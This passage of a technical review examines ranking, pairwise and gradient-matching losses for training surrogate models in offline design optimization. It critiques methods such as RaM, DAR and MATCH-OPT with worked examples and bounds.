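|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $s_i = y_i$ | The values |
| RankCosine | $s_i = c\,y_i$ for any $c > 0$ | The ratios between values |
| ListNet | $s_i = y_i + c$ for any $c$ | The differences between values |
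| RankNet, ListMLE | None; the loss approaches zero as all gaps grow in the right order | The order |

The RankCosine loss is zero only if the two vectors point in the same direction. ListNet's cross-entropy is lowest when $q = p$, and two sets of numbers give the same distribution only if they differ by a constant. So on a list of 1,000 designs, minimizing either loss fixes the other 999 predictions once one is known (for RankCosine, one with a nonzero score). Using separate lists adds little freedom, because a design gets the same prediction in every list, so lists that overlap must share the constant.

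RankCosine depends on the zero of the measurement scale, so converting temperatures from kelvins to degrees Celsius changes which predictions are best. ListNet depends on the unit but not the zero. Converting the same temperatures to degrees Fahrenheit makes every gap 1.8 times as large, which concentrates the target distribution more on the top designs. Neither conversion changes the order of the designs. Standardizing the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which is common in this field, sets the zero and unit the same way for every task, but that choice still affects the losses.

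Both losses are in fact close relatives of squared error. If $a$ is the best rescaling of the predictions, then

$$\min_a \sum_i (y_i - a s_i)^2 = \lVert y \rVert^2 \left(1 - \cos^2(y, s)\right),$$

where $\cos(y,s)$ is the fraction in the RankCosine formula. As long as the cosine is positive, lowering RankCosine on a list is the same as lowering the squared error that remains after the best rescaling. ListNet has a similar reading near its minimum. With $e_i = s_i - y_i$ for the error on design $i$, and $\bar e = \sum_i p_i e_i$ for the weighted average error, the loss exceeds its minimum by about

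$$\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i p_i \,(e_i - \bar e)^2.$$

This is a squared error with the common offset removed and weights proportional to $e^{y_i}$. For standardized scores, a design two standard deviations above the mean has about 7 times the weight of an average design and about 55 times the weight of one two standard deviations below it. This emphasis on good designs could well help a search that starts from the best of them. But that benefit is separate from any benefit of letting the model get the values wrong, and a weighted squared error could also provide it.

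RankNet and ListMLE discard the distances between measured values, and no finite predictions minimize either loss. Once the order is right, training keeps widening the gaps between predictions until it stops or a penalty on large weights balances the widening, so the final spacing depends on the training procedure as well as the data. But RankNet can retain distances if the target probabilities are less extreme. With a target of 0.6 instead of 1, the loss for a pair is lowest at a gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Burges and colleagues allowed for such targets but used 0 and 1 in nearly all their experiments.

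### The same order with different values

Xia and colleagues tested how much the values matter while the order stays the same. They generated lists of 15 points whose true score was $x_1 + 10x_2$ plus a little noise, with 100 lists each for training, validation and testing, and kept only the order of each list. RankCosine and ListNet need numbers as targets, so they converted each rank $r$ to a number in five ways: $\log(15-r)$, $\sqrt{15-r}$, $15-r$, $(15-r)^2$ and $e^{15-r}$. They then trained a linear model on each version, over 20 runs with different starting weights.

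RankCosine put an average of 91.7 percent of the lists in exactly the right order with the targets $15-r$, 4.7 percent with the exponential targets, and between 8 and 18 percent with the other three. ListNet varied less across targets, from 76.7 to 91.7 percent. ListMLE, which doesn't require a choice of targets, reached 92 percent. RankCosine's results also varied widely between runs. Xia and colleagues attribute this to its non-convex loss, which can make the outcome depend on the starting weights.

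All three losses are "consistent" as Xia and colleagues define it, meaning that minimizing any of them yields the right order given unlimited data, a model that can represent any function, and a condition on how orderings vary. The experiment shows how much their results can differ with limited data and a simple model. In offline design, the measured scores supply the targets, so nobody has to invent them. The spacing of the scores may also help the surrogate learn the shape of the true function, but that benefit would come from the values themselves rather than their order.

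### How RaM trains its surrogate

Tan and colleagues call their method RaM, short for "ranking-based model". Its two main versions use RankCosine and ListNet, which had the best average ranks among the ten losses they compared.

1. Draw 1,000 designs at random from the dataset, together with their scores, and store them as a list. Repeat until there are 10,000 lists.
2. Set up a neural network with two hidden layers of 2,048 units each. It takes one design at a time and returns one number.
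3. Apply the network to every design in a list, compute the ranking loss from the resulting numbers, and adjust the weights to reduce it. The optimizer is Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a small penalty on large weights.
4. Continue for 200 passes over the training data, holding back a fifth of the data for validation. Keep the version of the network with the lowest validation loss.

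Before the search begins, RaM also rescales the network's outputs, because a ranking loss may leave them on an arbitrary scale.

Tan and colleagues call the first step data augmentation, although it adds no measurements. A simpler approach would treat each training batch as a list, but then each design would be compared with only one set of other designs per pass. With 10,000 random lists of 1,000 designs each, two given designs appear together in about 100 lists on average for the Ant dataset and about four for TF-Bind-10, which has 50,000 designs. Almost every pair therefore enters the loss at some point. The list length follows LETOR 4.0, a standard collection of search-engine data.

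RankNet has a term for each pair of designs, so a list of 1,000 designs without ties produces 499,500 terms. RankCosine and the top-one form of ListNet need only sums over the 1,000 designs, and ListMLE can also avoid summing over pairs by reusing its partial sums.

The network for the Ant task has about 4.3 million weights and only 10,004 designs to fit, so many settings of the weights can fit the data. The validation step chooses among 200 of these settings by their loss on held-out designs. Those designs come from the same low-scoring part of the design space as the rest of the training data, so the step selects for good ranking there and does not test how well the network ranks the better designs that the search is meant to find.

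RaM's loss function is also closer to that of ordinary regression than its name suggests. Multiplying the weights and bias of the network's last layer by a positive constant multiplies every prediction by that constant. By the identity above, if the whole dataset formed a single list, the network with the lowest squared error would also have the lowest RankCosine loss, apart from the penalty on weights. Splitting the data into random lists of 1,000 changes this only slightly, because such lists have similar averages and spreads. In practice, training never finds the exact minimum, and the two losses may lead to different networks. Because the best fit is nearly the same for both, any advantage of RankCosine over squared error must come from how training proceeds or from the penalty on weights.

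### What the generalization bound covers

Tan and colleagues support their method with a theorem from Lan, Liu and colleagues (2009), in *Generalization Analysis of Listwise Learning-to-Rank Algorithms*. It limits how much worse a trained model can do on new lists than on the lists it learned from. Let $\hat R(f)$ be the average loss of a model $f$ on $n$ training lists, and $R(f)$ its expected loss on a new list. Then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every model in the class satisfies

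$$R(f) - \hat R(f) \;\le\; \frac{4BM\,C(\phi)\,N(\phi)}{\sqrt{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The models are linear, $f(x) = w \cdot x$, with $\lVert w \rVert \le B$, and every design has length at most $M$. The function $\phi$ transforms the scores before the loss compares them. It is increasing and always positive, for example $\phi(z) = e^z$. $N(\phi)$ is the steepest slope of $\phi$ over the possible predictions, and $C(\phi)$ depends on the loss. Since neither constant depends on $n$, the bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$.

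The theorem does not cover RaM, whose network is not linear. RaM's RankCosine also compares the raw predictions without applying a positive $\phi$, while the proof requires the transformed predictions to stay away from zero. Its ListNet uses the top-one form, while Lan and colleagues analyze the version with all $m!$ orderings.

Even for linear models, the bound can be too loose to be informative. RankCosine's constant is $C(\phi) = \sqrt{m}/(2\phi(-BM))$. With $\phi(z) = e^z$, predictions limited to the range from $-1$ to 1, and RaM's 10,000 lists of 1,000 designs, the first term of the bound is about 4.7. The normalized loss cannot exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out. ListNet's constant contains the factor $m!$, and $1{,}000!$ has 2,568 digits. ListMLE has the same constant without that factor, and its bound gets tighter as lists get longer. Someone choosing a loss by this theorem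 would therefore pick ListMLE over both of RaM's main losses.

The theorem also assumes that the lists are independent samples. This is reasonable in web search, where each list belongs to a new query with its own documents, but RaM draws all its lists from one fixed set of designs. Drawing a million lists instead of 10,000 would make the bound ten times smaller without any new measurements, but the bound would apply only to new lists of the same designs. A bound for new designs would have to account for how many distinct designs the data contain. *Two-Layer Generalization Analysis for Ranking Using Rademacher Average* (Chen, Liu and Ma, 2010) makes a related criticism of earlier work on web search, which could not explain what happens when the number of queries and the number of documents per query change together.

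The bound assumes that new lists come from the same distribution as the training lists. This is its most serious restriction for offline design, because the optimizer is meant to leave that distribution. Even if the assumption held, the bound would not favor ranking, because squared error also has bounds that shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$ under similar assumptions. Tan and colleagues write that they looked for conditions under which a model trained on ranks would order unfamiliar designs better than one trained on squared error, but found no such result, even in the literature on learning to rank.

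### An outlier in four measurements

Tan and colleagues give a special case in which they expect ranking to be more robust, rather than a general theorem. The true function is $f(x) = x^2$, and the data are $(1, 1)$, $(1.9, 3.7)$, $(2.1, 4.5)$ and $(2, -12)$. The last score should be 4 but has a large measurement error. The surrogate is a straight line $wx + b$. Since $f$ increases over this range, a line with a positive slope orders the designs correctly.

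Least squares fails here, as they say. The average of the $x$ values is 1.75, and the slope is

$$w = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - 1.75)\,y_i}{\sum_i (x_i - 1.75)^2} = \frac{-1.62}{0.77} \approx -2.1.$$

The reported slope for RankCosine is positive, but a line with a positive slope cannot minimize the loss. Multiplying a line by a positive constant gives another line, so the identity that relates RankCosine to squared error applies, and the line with the best cosine is a positive multiple of the least-squares line. The least-squares line has a negative slope, so the line with the best cosine must too. The least-squares line has a RankCosine loss of about 0.827, while every line with a positive slope has a loss above 0.895.

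Unfinished training may explain the reported result. Tan and colleagues fitted the line with 1,000 epochs of Adam at a learning rate of 0.001. Adam typically changes a parameter by no more than about the learning rate per update, so if each epoch was one update, the slope could move by only about 1 in total. A slope that started near 1 might not have had time to change sign.

Their larger experiments fit this explanation. They drew 100 points between 0 and 3 and added heavy-tailed noise, positive on the left half and negative on the right, to hide the upward trend. Across all noise levels, the least-squares slope ranged from 1.61 to $-22.66$, but the RankCosine slope stayed between 0.74 and 1.02. In one setting, every point was noisy and the noise was usually much larger than the differences in $x^2$, so nearly every comparison between a point on the left and one on the right was reversed.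 A loss that followed the order of those data would also give a negative slope, yet the reported RankCosine slope was 0.95. This suggests that the line had barely moved from its starting point, rather than that the loss was robust to the noise.

RankNet does give a positive slope on the four-point example. The measured order, from best to worst, is $x = 2.1$, $1.9$, $1$, $2$. Subtracting the $x$ value of the worse design from that of the better one gives, for the six pairs,

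$$0.2,\quad 1.1,\quad 0.1,\quad 0.9,\quad -0.1,\quad -1.0,$$

which sum to 1.2. For a flat line, the derivative of the RankNet loss with respect to the slope is minus half this sum, or $-0.6$, so tilting the line upward lowers the loss. Because the loss is convex in the slope, its minimum must lie at a positive value, which turns out to be about 0.82. ListMLE also has its minimum at a positive slope, of about 0.2.

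These results would be the same if the corrupted score were $-12{,}000$, since the order would not change, but the least-squares slope would fall to about $-3{,}900$. In 2005, Burges and colleagues similarly expected RankNet's loss to be less sensitive to noisy labels than a quadratic loss, because the RankNet penalty for a badly misordered pair grows only linearly with the gap.

ListNet also gives a positive slope, about 3.75, but for a different reason. Its weights are proportional to $e^{y_i}$, so a score of $-12$ has almost no influence. This doesn't protect against false high scores, which are more dangerous for a search that climbs toward high predictions. If the corrupted score had been $+12$, that design would have had 99.9 percent of the target distribution, and a flexible surrogate would have learned a false peak there.

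The robustness claim therefore holds for RankNet and ListMLE, which limit the influence of a wildly wrong measurement because they use only its rank. It holds for ListNet when the wrong measurement is too low, and it fails for RankCosine, the loss Tan and colleagues used to demonstrate it. These cases all involve errors in the dataset, whereas the false peak in the one-dimensional example formed beyond four exact measurements, with no outlier for a robust loss to discount.

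## Learning from pairs of designs

Comparing two measured designs shows only which one scored higher. A hundred measurements give 4,950 comparisons, but these are no substitute for more data, because the 99 comparisons between neighbors in the ranking determine the rest. Turning values into comparisons removes information and adds none, but this can still improve a surrogate if the removed information is misleading.

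The clearest case for learning from comparisons is an assay (a laboratory test) that reports an unknown increasing function $g$ of the quantity of interest $f(x)$. The reading is $y = g(f(x))$. Since $g$ is increasing, $y_i > y_j$ exactly when $f(x_i) > f(x_j)$, so every comparison is correct whatever $g$ is. The gaps between readings, however, depend on $g$ as well as on $f$.

Suppose a binding assay reports the percentage of a target protein that a drug occupies, $100f/(1+f)$, where $f$ is the drug's binding strength. Doubling $f$ from 1 to 2 raises the reading from 50 to 66.7, but doubling it from 50 to 100 raises the reading only from 98.0 to 99.0. A surrogate that predicted 98.5 for both of the stronger drugs would have almost no squared error on them, yet it would miss a twofold improvement. A pairwise loss gives the two comparisons equal weight. If chemists know the formula, they can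 convert the readings back to binding strengths, which also preserves the sizes of the differences between drugs, so comparisons are the better evidence only when $g$ is unknown.

Noise weakens the argument. If each reading has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the two stronger drugs come out in the wrong order about 37 percent of the time, and the two weaker ones almost never do, because the distortion has made the gap between the stronger drugs small compared with the noise. This assay is therefore least reliable at comparing the best designs, which matter most to a search. An assay with a detection limit instead cannot distinguish the weak designs from one another.

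### Why a distorted score is harder to learn

A surrogate fitted to the readings would still be useful for search, because $g(f(x))$ and $f(x)$ have the same maximizers. But *Contrastive losses as generalized models of global epistasis* (Brookes, Otwinowski and Sinai, 2023) argues against fitting the readings, because the distortion can turn a simple function into a complicated one. The paper is about protein design, where epistasis means an interaction between positions in a sequence. "Global epistasis" is the hypothesis that the measured values are an increasing nonlinear function of a simple underlying function. The nonlinearity may come from the protein's physics or from the assay.

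For sequences of $L$ positions with two possible letters each, coded as $-1$ and $1$, any score can be written as a sum of interactions:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \beta_{ij} x_i x_j + \cdots$$

The full sum has $2^L$ coefficients. A function is sparse if only a few of them are large, and biologists have found several measured protein functions to be sparse. An increasing transformation can destroy this property. Take two positions that simply add up, $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$. Then

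$$e^{x_1 + x_2} \approx 2.38 + 1.81\,(x_1 + x_2) + 1.38\,x_1 x_2,$$

which contains an interaction that $f$ lacks. With ten additive positions, $f$ has ten nonzero coefficients and $e^f$ has all 1,024.

Brookes and colleagues make the point general with an uncertainty principle. For a list of numbers $v$, let $p_i = v_i^2/\lVert v\rVert^2$ and let $H(v) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. This entropy is zero if a single entry holds all the weight, and it reaches $L\log 2$ if all $2^L$ entries have the same size. If $f$ stands for the list of all scores and $\beta$ for the list of all coefficients, then

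$$H(f) + H(\beta) \ge L \log 2.$$

The scores and the coefficients therefore cannot both concentrate on a few entries. An exponential distortion makes a few sequences score much higher than the rest, which lowers $H(f)$. If $H(f)$ falls far enough, the coefficients have to spread out.

The last step of the argument draws on compressed sensing, a family of methods for recovering sparse signals. The number of exact measurements these methods need to recover a function with $S$ nonzero coefficients out of $N$ grows like $S \log N$, so a distorted function, which has a larger $S$, needs more measurements. The methods minimize a squared error, and Brookes and colleagues suppose that neural networks trained on squared error also need more data when the function is distorted. They acknowledge that this is an analogy and that they have no theorem to support it.

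Their remedy is the Bradley–Terry loss, which has the same formula as RankNet. The loss uses only the order of the readings, so distorting them with an increasing function does not change it.

Brookes and colleagues tested the idea on random sparse functions of ten positions. They distorted each function with an exponential, a sigmoid or a cubic, trained small networks on 256 of the 1,024 sequences, and measured how well the predictions ranked all 1,024. As the distortion made the coefficients denser, networks trained on squared error ranked worse, while those trained on the Bradley–Terry loss often still ranked almost perfectly. In another test, the Bradley–Terry network was trained on every sequence of eight positions and recovered the undistorted function almost exactly, up to a shift and a rescaling. Countless other functions would have ranked the sequences equally well, and the paper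 does not explain why training produced this one.

That result is directly relevant to whether a ranking loss can lead to a safer surrogate, because the loss apparently steered training toward the simplest of the many functions that fit the data. But the network trained on a random sample of sequences from the whole space, or on all of them, so it did not have to extrapolate from poor designs to good ones.

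### Results on measured proteins

FLIP, a benchmark for protein models, comes closer to that situation. It has 15 tasks built from three datasets: binding by variants of the protein GB1, the viability of AAV virus shells, and the heat stability of many distantly related proteins. In some tasks, models train on sequences with few mutations and are tested on sequences with more. In the two "low-vs-high" tasks, they train on low-scoring sequences and are tested on high-scoring ones, as in offline design.

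Brookes and colleagues trained the same convolutional network with each loss, from ten random starting points. The table gives some of the results. Spearman correlation measures how well the predicted ranking agrees with the true one, with 1 for perfect agreement. Top-10% recall is the fraction of the true top 10% of test sequences that the model also ranks in its top 10%. Random ranking would give about 0.10.

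| Task | Spearman, squared error | Spearman, Bradley–Terry | Recall, squared error | Recall, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB1, 3-vs-rest | 0.814 | 0.880 | 0.539 | 0.664 |
| GB1, low-vs-high | 0.499 | 0.567 | 0.381 | 0.443 |
| AAV, 1-vs-rest | 0.335 | 0.485 | 0.052 | 0.143 |
| AAV, 2-vs-rest | 0.748 | 0.798 | 0.490 | 0.457 |
| AAV, low-vs-high | 0.401 | 0.410 | 0.180 | 0.170 |
| Heat stability, human | 0.511 | 0.589 | 0.382 | 0.405 |

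The Bradley–Terry loss had the higher average Spearman correlation on 14 of the 15 tasks and the higher average recall on 11. Squared error had significantly better recall on two AAV tasks, 2-vs-rest and low-vs-high, according to the paper's table, although the text concludes that the Bradley–Terry loss never did worse. On both tasks, the Bradley–Terry network ranked the test set better overall but found fewer of the best sequences, which a search depends on. The Bradley–Terry loss helped on the GB1 low-vs-high task, but on the AAV low-vs-high task it made little difference, and the results were poor with either loss.

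The experiments also only partly test the effect of noise. The simulations used either no noise or simple Gaussian noise, whereas many protein assays count DNA sequences and have more complicated errors.

### Comparisons across laboratories

Comparisons can also be better evidence than values when data are pooled from different sources. Two laboratories may measure the same property with different assays, each with its own unknown $g$. A reading of 40 from one cannot be compared with a reading of 30 from the other, but comparisons within each laboratory remain valid, so a surrogate can train on both sets at once. *Sequence-based deep learning antibody design for in silico antibody affinity maturation* (2021) replaced binding energies with comparisons between mutants of the same antibody to reduce errors from mixing sources. *Scientific Discovery under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity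 Pairwise Rankings* (2026) applies pairwise rankings to tests of differing accuracy.

Comparisons within separate datasets don't establish how designs from different datasets rank against each other. If one laboratory finds that A beats B and another that C beats D, nothing in those results relates A to C. Unless the laboratories have measured some designs in common, the surrogate has to infer the relation from similarities between the designs. Converting every reading to a common unit avoids this problem but assumes that the conversion removes the differences between assays. *AbLWR* (2026), for example, pools antibody measurements from eight public repositories, expresses them all as the logarithm of the same binding constant, and then trains with the listwise loss ListMLE.

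Pooling fails when the datasets measure properties that rank designs differently. An antibody may bind one virus better than another antibody does but bind a second virus worse, and then no increasing function maps one set of scores to the other. *AbICL* (2026) starts from the premise that one ranking function may not be enough for all targets, so it gives the model a few labeled comparisons for the current target along with the pair to be ranked. On AbRank, a benchmark for antibody ranking, this method beat earlier ranking methods on almost all data splits.

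### Ranking surrogates in Bayesian optimization

In each round of Bayesian optimization, a surrogate predicts each candidate's score, usually with an estimate of its uncertainty. A selection rule then picks the next candidates to measure, and the results are added to the training data. Some versions have long relied on comparisons because the user can state preferences but not scores. *Top-k Ranking Bayesian Optimization* (Nguyen, Tay and colleagues, 2020) extends these versions to ties and to rankings of the best few options. *Ranking over Regression for Bayesian Optimization and Molecule Selection* (Tom, Lo and colleagues, 2024) trains the surrogate on the order of the scores even though the numerical scores are available.

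Tom and colleagues drew their candidates from fixed lists of molecules. One group of tasks used samples of 2,000 drug-like molecules from the ZINC database, with 12 computed objectives. The other used 30 datasets of measured drug activity from MoleculeACE, a collection rich in activity cliffs, where a small change to a molecule changes its potency sharply. They started each run with 10 random molecules and measured 100 more, retraining the surrogate after every five. They compared squared error with a pairwise loss in three kinds of network: a plain one, a Bayesian one that estimates its uncertainty, and a graph network that takes a molecule's atoms and bonds as input. They also tested a Gaussian process, a standard regression model for small datasets. They ran every combination 20 times.

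Each run's score was the fraction of the 100 best molecules found so far, averaged over the run. On the ZINC tasks, picking molecules at random would score about 0.03. The pairwise loss had a higher average than squared error on 11 of the 12 tasks for the graph network, 8 for the Bayesian network and 7 for the plain network. The largest gain was on the Median 1 task, where the graph network's score rose from 0.269 to 0.436. On Fexofenadine, which combines several desired properties, the plain network did much better with squared error (0.112 against 0.065), and so did the Bayesian network (0.093 against 0.067). Squared error also scored slightly higher for all three networks on LogP, a measure related to solubility.

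Some of the graph network's gains came on tasks where it had scored very low with squared error. Its scores were 0.007 on Fexofenadine, 0.008 on Perindopril and 0.018 on Osimertinib, all worse than random picks. The pairwise loss raised them to 0.047, 0.050 and 0.110. These gains are weaker evidence against regression than beating a regression model that works, because the squared-error network had failed with so few measurements.

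The Gaussian process was such a model, and it remained the best choice on the smoother ZINC datasets. When Tom and colleagues switched to expected improvement, another common selection rule, a ranking network had the best average on six of the 12 tasks, the Gaussian process on four, and a network trained on squared error on two. On MoleculeACE, the plain and Bayesian networks with the pairwise loss did about as well as the Gaussian process or better, while the graph network tended to do worse than it with either loss. This fits the paper's explanation that sharp cliffs hurt regression more than ranking, because a cliff counts as only one comparison whatever its height.

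Tom and colleagues also tested which properties of a surrogate correlate with a successful search. They measured ranking on molecules held out of the search with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Across the ZINC tasks, tau's correlation with the final result was between 0.80 and 0.92, depending on the surrogate. The correlation was lower on MoleculeACE, and it was not significant for the graph network on one group of datasets. $R^2$, the usual measure of accuracy in predicted values, did not correlate significantly with the result, even for models trained on squared error. The pairwise loss improved ranking over regression most clearly at the start of a run, and regression largely caught up as measurements accumulated.

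None of this tests how a ranking surrogate behaves when an optimizer exploits it, because the search could choose only from an existing list and each molecule the surrogate ranked too high soon received a true score. Tan and colleagues tried a ranking loss in BO-qEI, an offline version of Bayesian optimization in which the surrogate's predictions replace new measurements. Replacing squared error with ListNet raised the best score from 0.382 to 0.509 on Superconductor, from 0.802 to 0.912 on TF-Bind-8, and from 0.628 to 0.653 on TF-Bind-10. On the two robot tasks, the scores were identical to three decimals, which suggests that the surrogate had little influence on those results.

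More recent work applies these losses to protein language models, which are large networks pretrained on natural protein sequences. Bayesian optimization needs credible uncertainty estimates, which a ranking loss does not provide by itself. Hawkins-Hooker, Duckworth and Bent, in *Preferential Bayesian Optimisation for Protein Design with Fine-Tuned Protein Language Model Ensembles*, found that language models fine-tuned on rankings can give uncertainty estimates about as reliable as those from ensembles of convolutional networks, with better predictions. *Post Hoc Regression Refinement via Pairwise Rankings* (2025) keeps a regression model and uses pairwise rankings to refine its predictions afterward.

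### Which pairs to compare

A dataset of 10,000 designs contains about 50 million pairs, and some are more useful for training than others. If two true scores differ by one standard deviation of the measurement noise, the measured order is wrong about 24 percent of the time. If they differ by three standard deviations, it is wrong less than 2 percent of the time, but a surrogate may order such a pair correctly without training on it. Tom and colleagues drew pairs at random, two for every measured molecule. Lee and colleagues report in *Fine-Tuning Protein Language Models by Ranking Protein Fitness* that the choice of pairs was crucial when they adapted protein language models, in some cases with fewer than 200 measurements.

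For a search, the useful pairs are those that separate good designs from the rest. Lyu and colleagues build their method, distribution-aware ranking (DAR), around these pairs:

1. Sort the dataset by measured score and split it into the top 20 percent and the remaining 80 percent.
2. Draw a training pair. With probability 0.9, take one design from the top group and one from the rest. With probability 0.1, take both from the top group.
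3. Compute the surrogate's two predictions and apply the margin loss below. Adjust the network's weights to reduce it, and repeat from step 2.
4. After training, rescale the predictions to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the dataset.
5. Run gradient ascent on the rescaled surrogate, starting from designs in the top group.

If $x_1$ is the design that should rank higher, the loss is

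$$\ell(x_1, x_2) = \max\big(0,\; 0.4 - (\hat f_\theta(x_1) - \hat f_\theta(x_2))\big).$$

Suppose that the surrogate predicts 0.7 for a top design and 0.5 for one from the rest. The order is right, but the gap of 0.2 is smaller than the margin of 0.4, so the loss is the remaining 0.2. Training pushes the first prediction up and the second down with equal force until they are 0.4 apart and the loss is zero. If the predictions were swapped, the loss would be 0.6, but the push would be equally strong. The measured scores are used only to assign each design to a group. The loss therefore requires the same gap of 0.4 between a design that barely made the top 20 percent and one that barely missed it as between the best design and the worst.

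Tom and colleagues used the same formula with a margin of zero. With that margin, a surrogate that predicts the same score for every design also reaches the minimum loss of zero. A positive margin prevents this. Unlike the RankNet loss, the margin loss can reach its minimum with finite predictions.

The 90:10 mixture is close to what random sampling would give if pairs within the lower 80 percent of designs were discarded. Among all pairs in a dataset, 32 percent join the top fifth to the rest, 4 percent lie within the top fifth, and 64 percent lie within the rest. Discarding the last kind leaves the other two in a ratio of 89 to 11. DAR is therefore almost the same as ordinary pairwise training without the comparisons among the lower 80 percent. Besides giving up the designs' values, it lets the surrogate rank those lower designs in any order among themselves. If scores rise steadily from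 the worst designs to the middling ones, that trend could help a search find the direction of improvement, but DAR can learn it only from the split between the top fifth and the rest.

The top group is also the best only within the dataset. For TF-Bind-8, it lies between the 40th and 50th percentiles of all sequences.

Lyu and colleagues write that pairs within the top group encourage consistent ranking among good designs. This requires putting the better design first, but their printed algorithm draws the two designs at random and does not sort them. Without sorting, each pair would appear equally often in both orders. The average loss would then be the same for any gap between the two predictions up to 0.4 and would grow beyond that, so these pairs would keep the top designs' predictions close together without training the model to order them. In the paper's tests, the size of the top group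 mattered more than the share of such pairs. Shrinking the group to 5 percent cut the Superconductor score from 0.506 to 0.405, barely above the best design in the dataset.

### Labels from a vote of surrogates

Chen, Beckham and colleagues (2023), in *Parallel-mentoring for Offline Model-based Optimization*, use votes among three surrogates to compare designs near the current point of the search, where the dataset has no comparisons. They train the surrogates on the same dataset from different starting weights. At each step of the search, they sample ten designs near the current one, which gives 45 pairs, and label the better design in each pair by majority vote. A further step adjusts the labels so that training on them also keeps the squared error on the real data low, and the surrogates then train on the adjusted labels with the Bradley–Terry loss. The final labels differed from a single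 surrogate's own labels on 13.5 percent of pairs for the D'Kitty robot and 8.4 percent for TF-Bind-8, and about 63 percent of the changed labels matched the true scores. Since a wrong change replaces a label that was right, the net gain in accuracy was only about 3.5 and 2.2 percentage points. Voting can correct an error that one surrogate makes alone, but three surrogates with the same training data may well share a false peak. They would then all rate designs nearer the peak as better, and this shared error would become a training label.

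## Matching gradients instead of values

Gradient ascent follows the surrogate's slope, and a surrogate can have accurate values but very inaccurate slopes. Take the earlier true score, $f(x) = 8x - x^2$, and add a small, fast ripple:

$$\hat f(x) = 8x - x^2 + 0.01\sin(1000x).$$

No prediction is off by more than 0.01, but the slope is off by as much as $0.01 \times 1000 = 10$. Near $x = 3$, where the true slope is 2, the surrogate's slope swings between about $-8$ and $12$ every 0.006 units. Gradient ascent stops at the top of the nearest ripple if its steps are very small, and jumps back and forth erratically at the earlier step size of 0.05. The surrogate's highest point still has a true score within 0.02 of the best, so an optimizer that could check every design would succeed.

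Accurate gradients, however, keep differences in value accurate. If the gradient is wrong by at most $\delta$ at every design, the predicted difference in value between two designs is wrong by at most $\delta$ times the distance between them.

### What gradient errors can cost a search

Hoang, Fadhel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Surrogates for Offline Black-Box Optimization via Gradient Matching*, derive a bound on the damage that gradient errors can do, and use it to motivate a training method called MATCH-OPT. The bound compares two runs of plain gradient ascent from the same starting design, each with $m$ steps of size $\lambda$. One run follows the true gradient and ends at $x_m$. The other follows the surrogate's gradient and ends at $\hat x_m$. Wherever they start,

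$$\big|f(x_m) - f(\hat x_m)\big| \;\le\; m\lambda\ell\,(1+\lambda\mu)^{m-1}\,\max_x \big\lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla \hat f_\theta(x)\big\rVert .$$

Here $\ell$ is the most that $f$ can change per unit of distance, so the gradient of $f$ is never longer than $\ell$. The constant $\mu$ is the most that the gradient can change per unit of distance, and it is large for functions with sharp peaks. The last factor is the largest gradient error at any design.

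The proof compares a series of searches that follow the surrogate for the first $k$ steps and the true gradient after that. Raising $k$ by one changes a single step, which moves the search by at most $\lambda$ times the gradient error. Both searches then follow the true gradient, and each further step multiplies the distance between them by at most $1 + \lambda\mu$. After at most $m-1$ such steps, their scores differ by at most $\ell$ times the distance between them. Going from $k = 0$ to $k = m$ takes $m$ such changes, which gives the factor $m$.

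The bound's usefulness depends heavily on $\mu$. For robots and other continuous designs, Hoang and colleagues searched with $m = 150$ and $\lambda = 0.001$. If $\ell = 1$, the factor in front of the gradient error is about 0.66 for $\mu = 10$ and about 220,000 for $\mu = 100$. A cruder bound follows from how far each search can move. With $\ell = 1$, 150 steps of size 0.001 can move the search on the true objective by at most 0.15 and the search on the surrogate by at most $0.15(1+\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the largest gradient error. The two final scores can therefore differ by at most $0.30 + 0.15\,\delta$. The theorem gives a tighter bound only if $\delta$ is below about 0.59 for $\mu = 10$, or about 0.0000014 for $\mu = 100$.

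Hoang and colleagues write that the bound no longer depends on the number of steps if $\lambda \le 1/m$, and that all their experiments meet this condition. The factor then stays below $\ell e^{\mu}$, but for $\mu = 100$ this is still about $2.7 \times 10^{43}\,\ell$. But the experiments on DNA sequences used $\lambda = 0.01$, which exceeds the limit of $1/150 \approx 0.0067$. With that step size, even $\mu = 10$ gives a factor of about 2.2 million.

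The theorem also assumes plain gradient ascent, but the experiments searched with Adam. Adam divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so doubling the surrogate's gradient everywhere would barely change the path, yet it would count as a large error in the bound.

The most important restriction is that the maximum runs over the whole design space. The theorem doesn't show that matching the gradient on the offline data is enough, although the abstract and conclusion describe the bound in those terms. Its proof requires small errors at the designs that the surrogate's search visits, most of which lie outside the dataset. In the one-dimensional example with the false peak, the slope error is at most 0.9 at the four measured designs but reaches about 11 near $x = 6$, on the way to the false peak.

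### How MATCH-OPT trains its surrogate

Nobody has measured the gradient of $f$, so a surrogate cannot train on it directly. But the gradient determines how much the score rises between two designs. For a straight line from $x$ to $x'$,

$$f(x') - f(x) = (x'-x)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla f\big(x + t(x'-x)\big)\,dt.$$

The left side is known for any two designs in the dataset. MATCH-OPT puts the surrogate's gradient into the right side and trains the surrogate to make the two sides agree:

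1. Sort the dataset into bins by score percentile. Draw one design from each bin and arrange the designs into a path along which the score never falls.
2. For each pair of neighbors on the path, compute the surrogate's gradient at six evenly spaced points on the line between them. These points divide the line into five intervals.
3. Estimate the integral with the trapezoid rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each interval. With $\Delta x = x' - x$, $\Delta y = y' - y$ and $g_u = \nabla \hat f_\theta(x + \tfrac{u}{5}\Delta x)$, the loss for the pair is

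$$\Big(\Delta y - \tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{u=1}^{5} \Delta x\cdot (g_{u-1} + g_u)\Big)^2 .$$

4. Add the ordinary squared error of the predictions for the designs on the path, and adjust the network's weights to reduce the total.
5. After training, run 150 steps of Adam on the surrogate from 128 starting designs.

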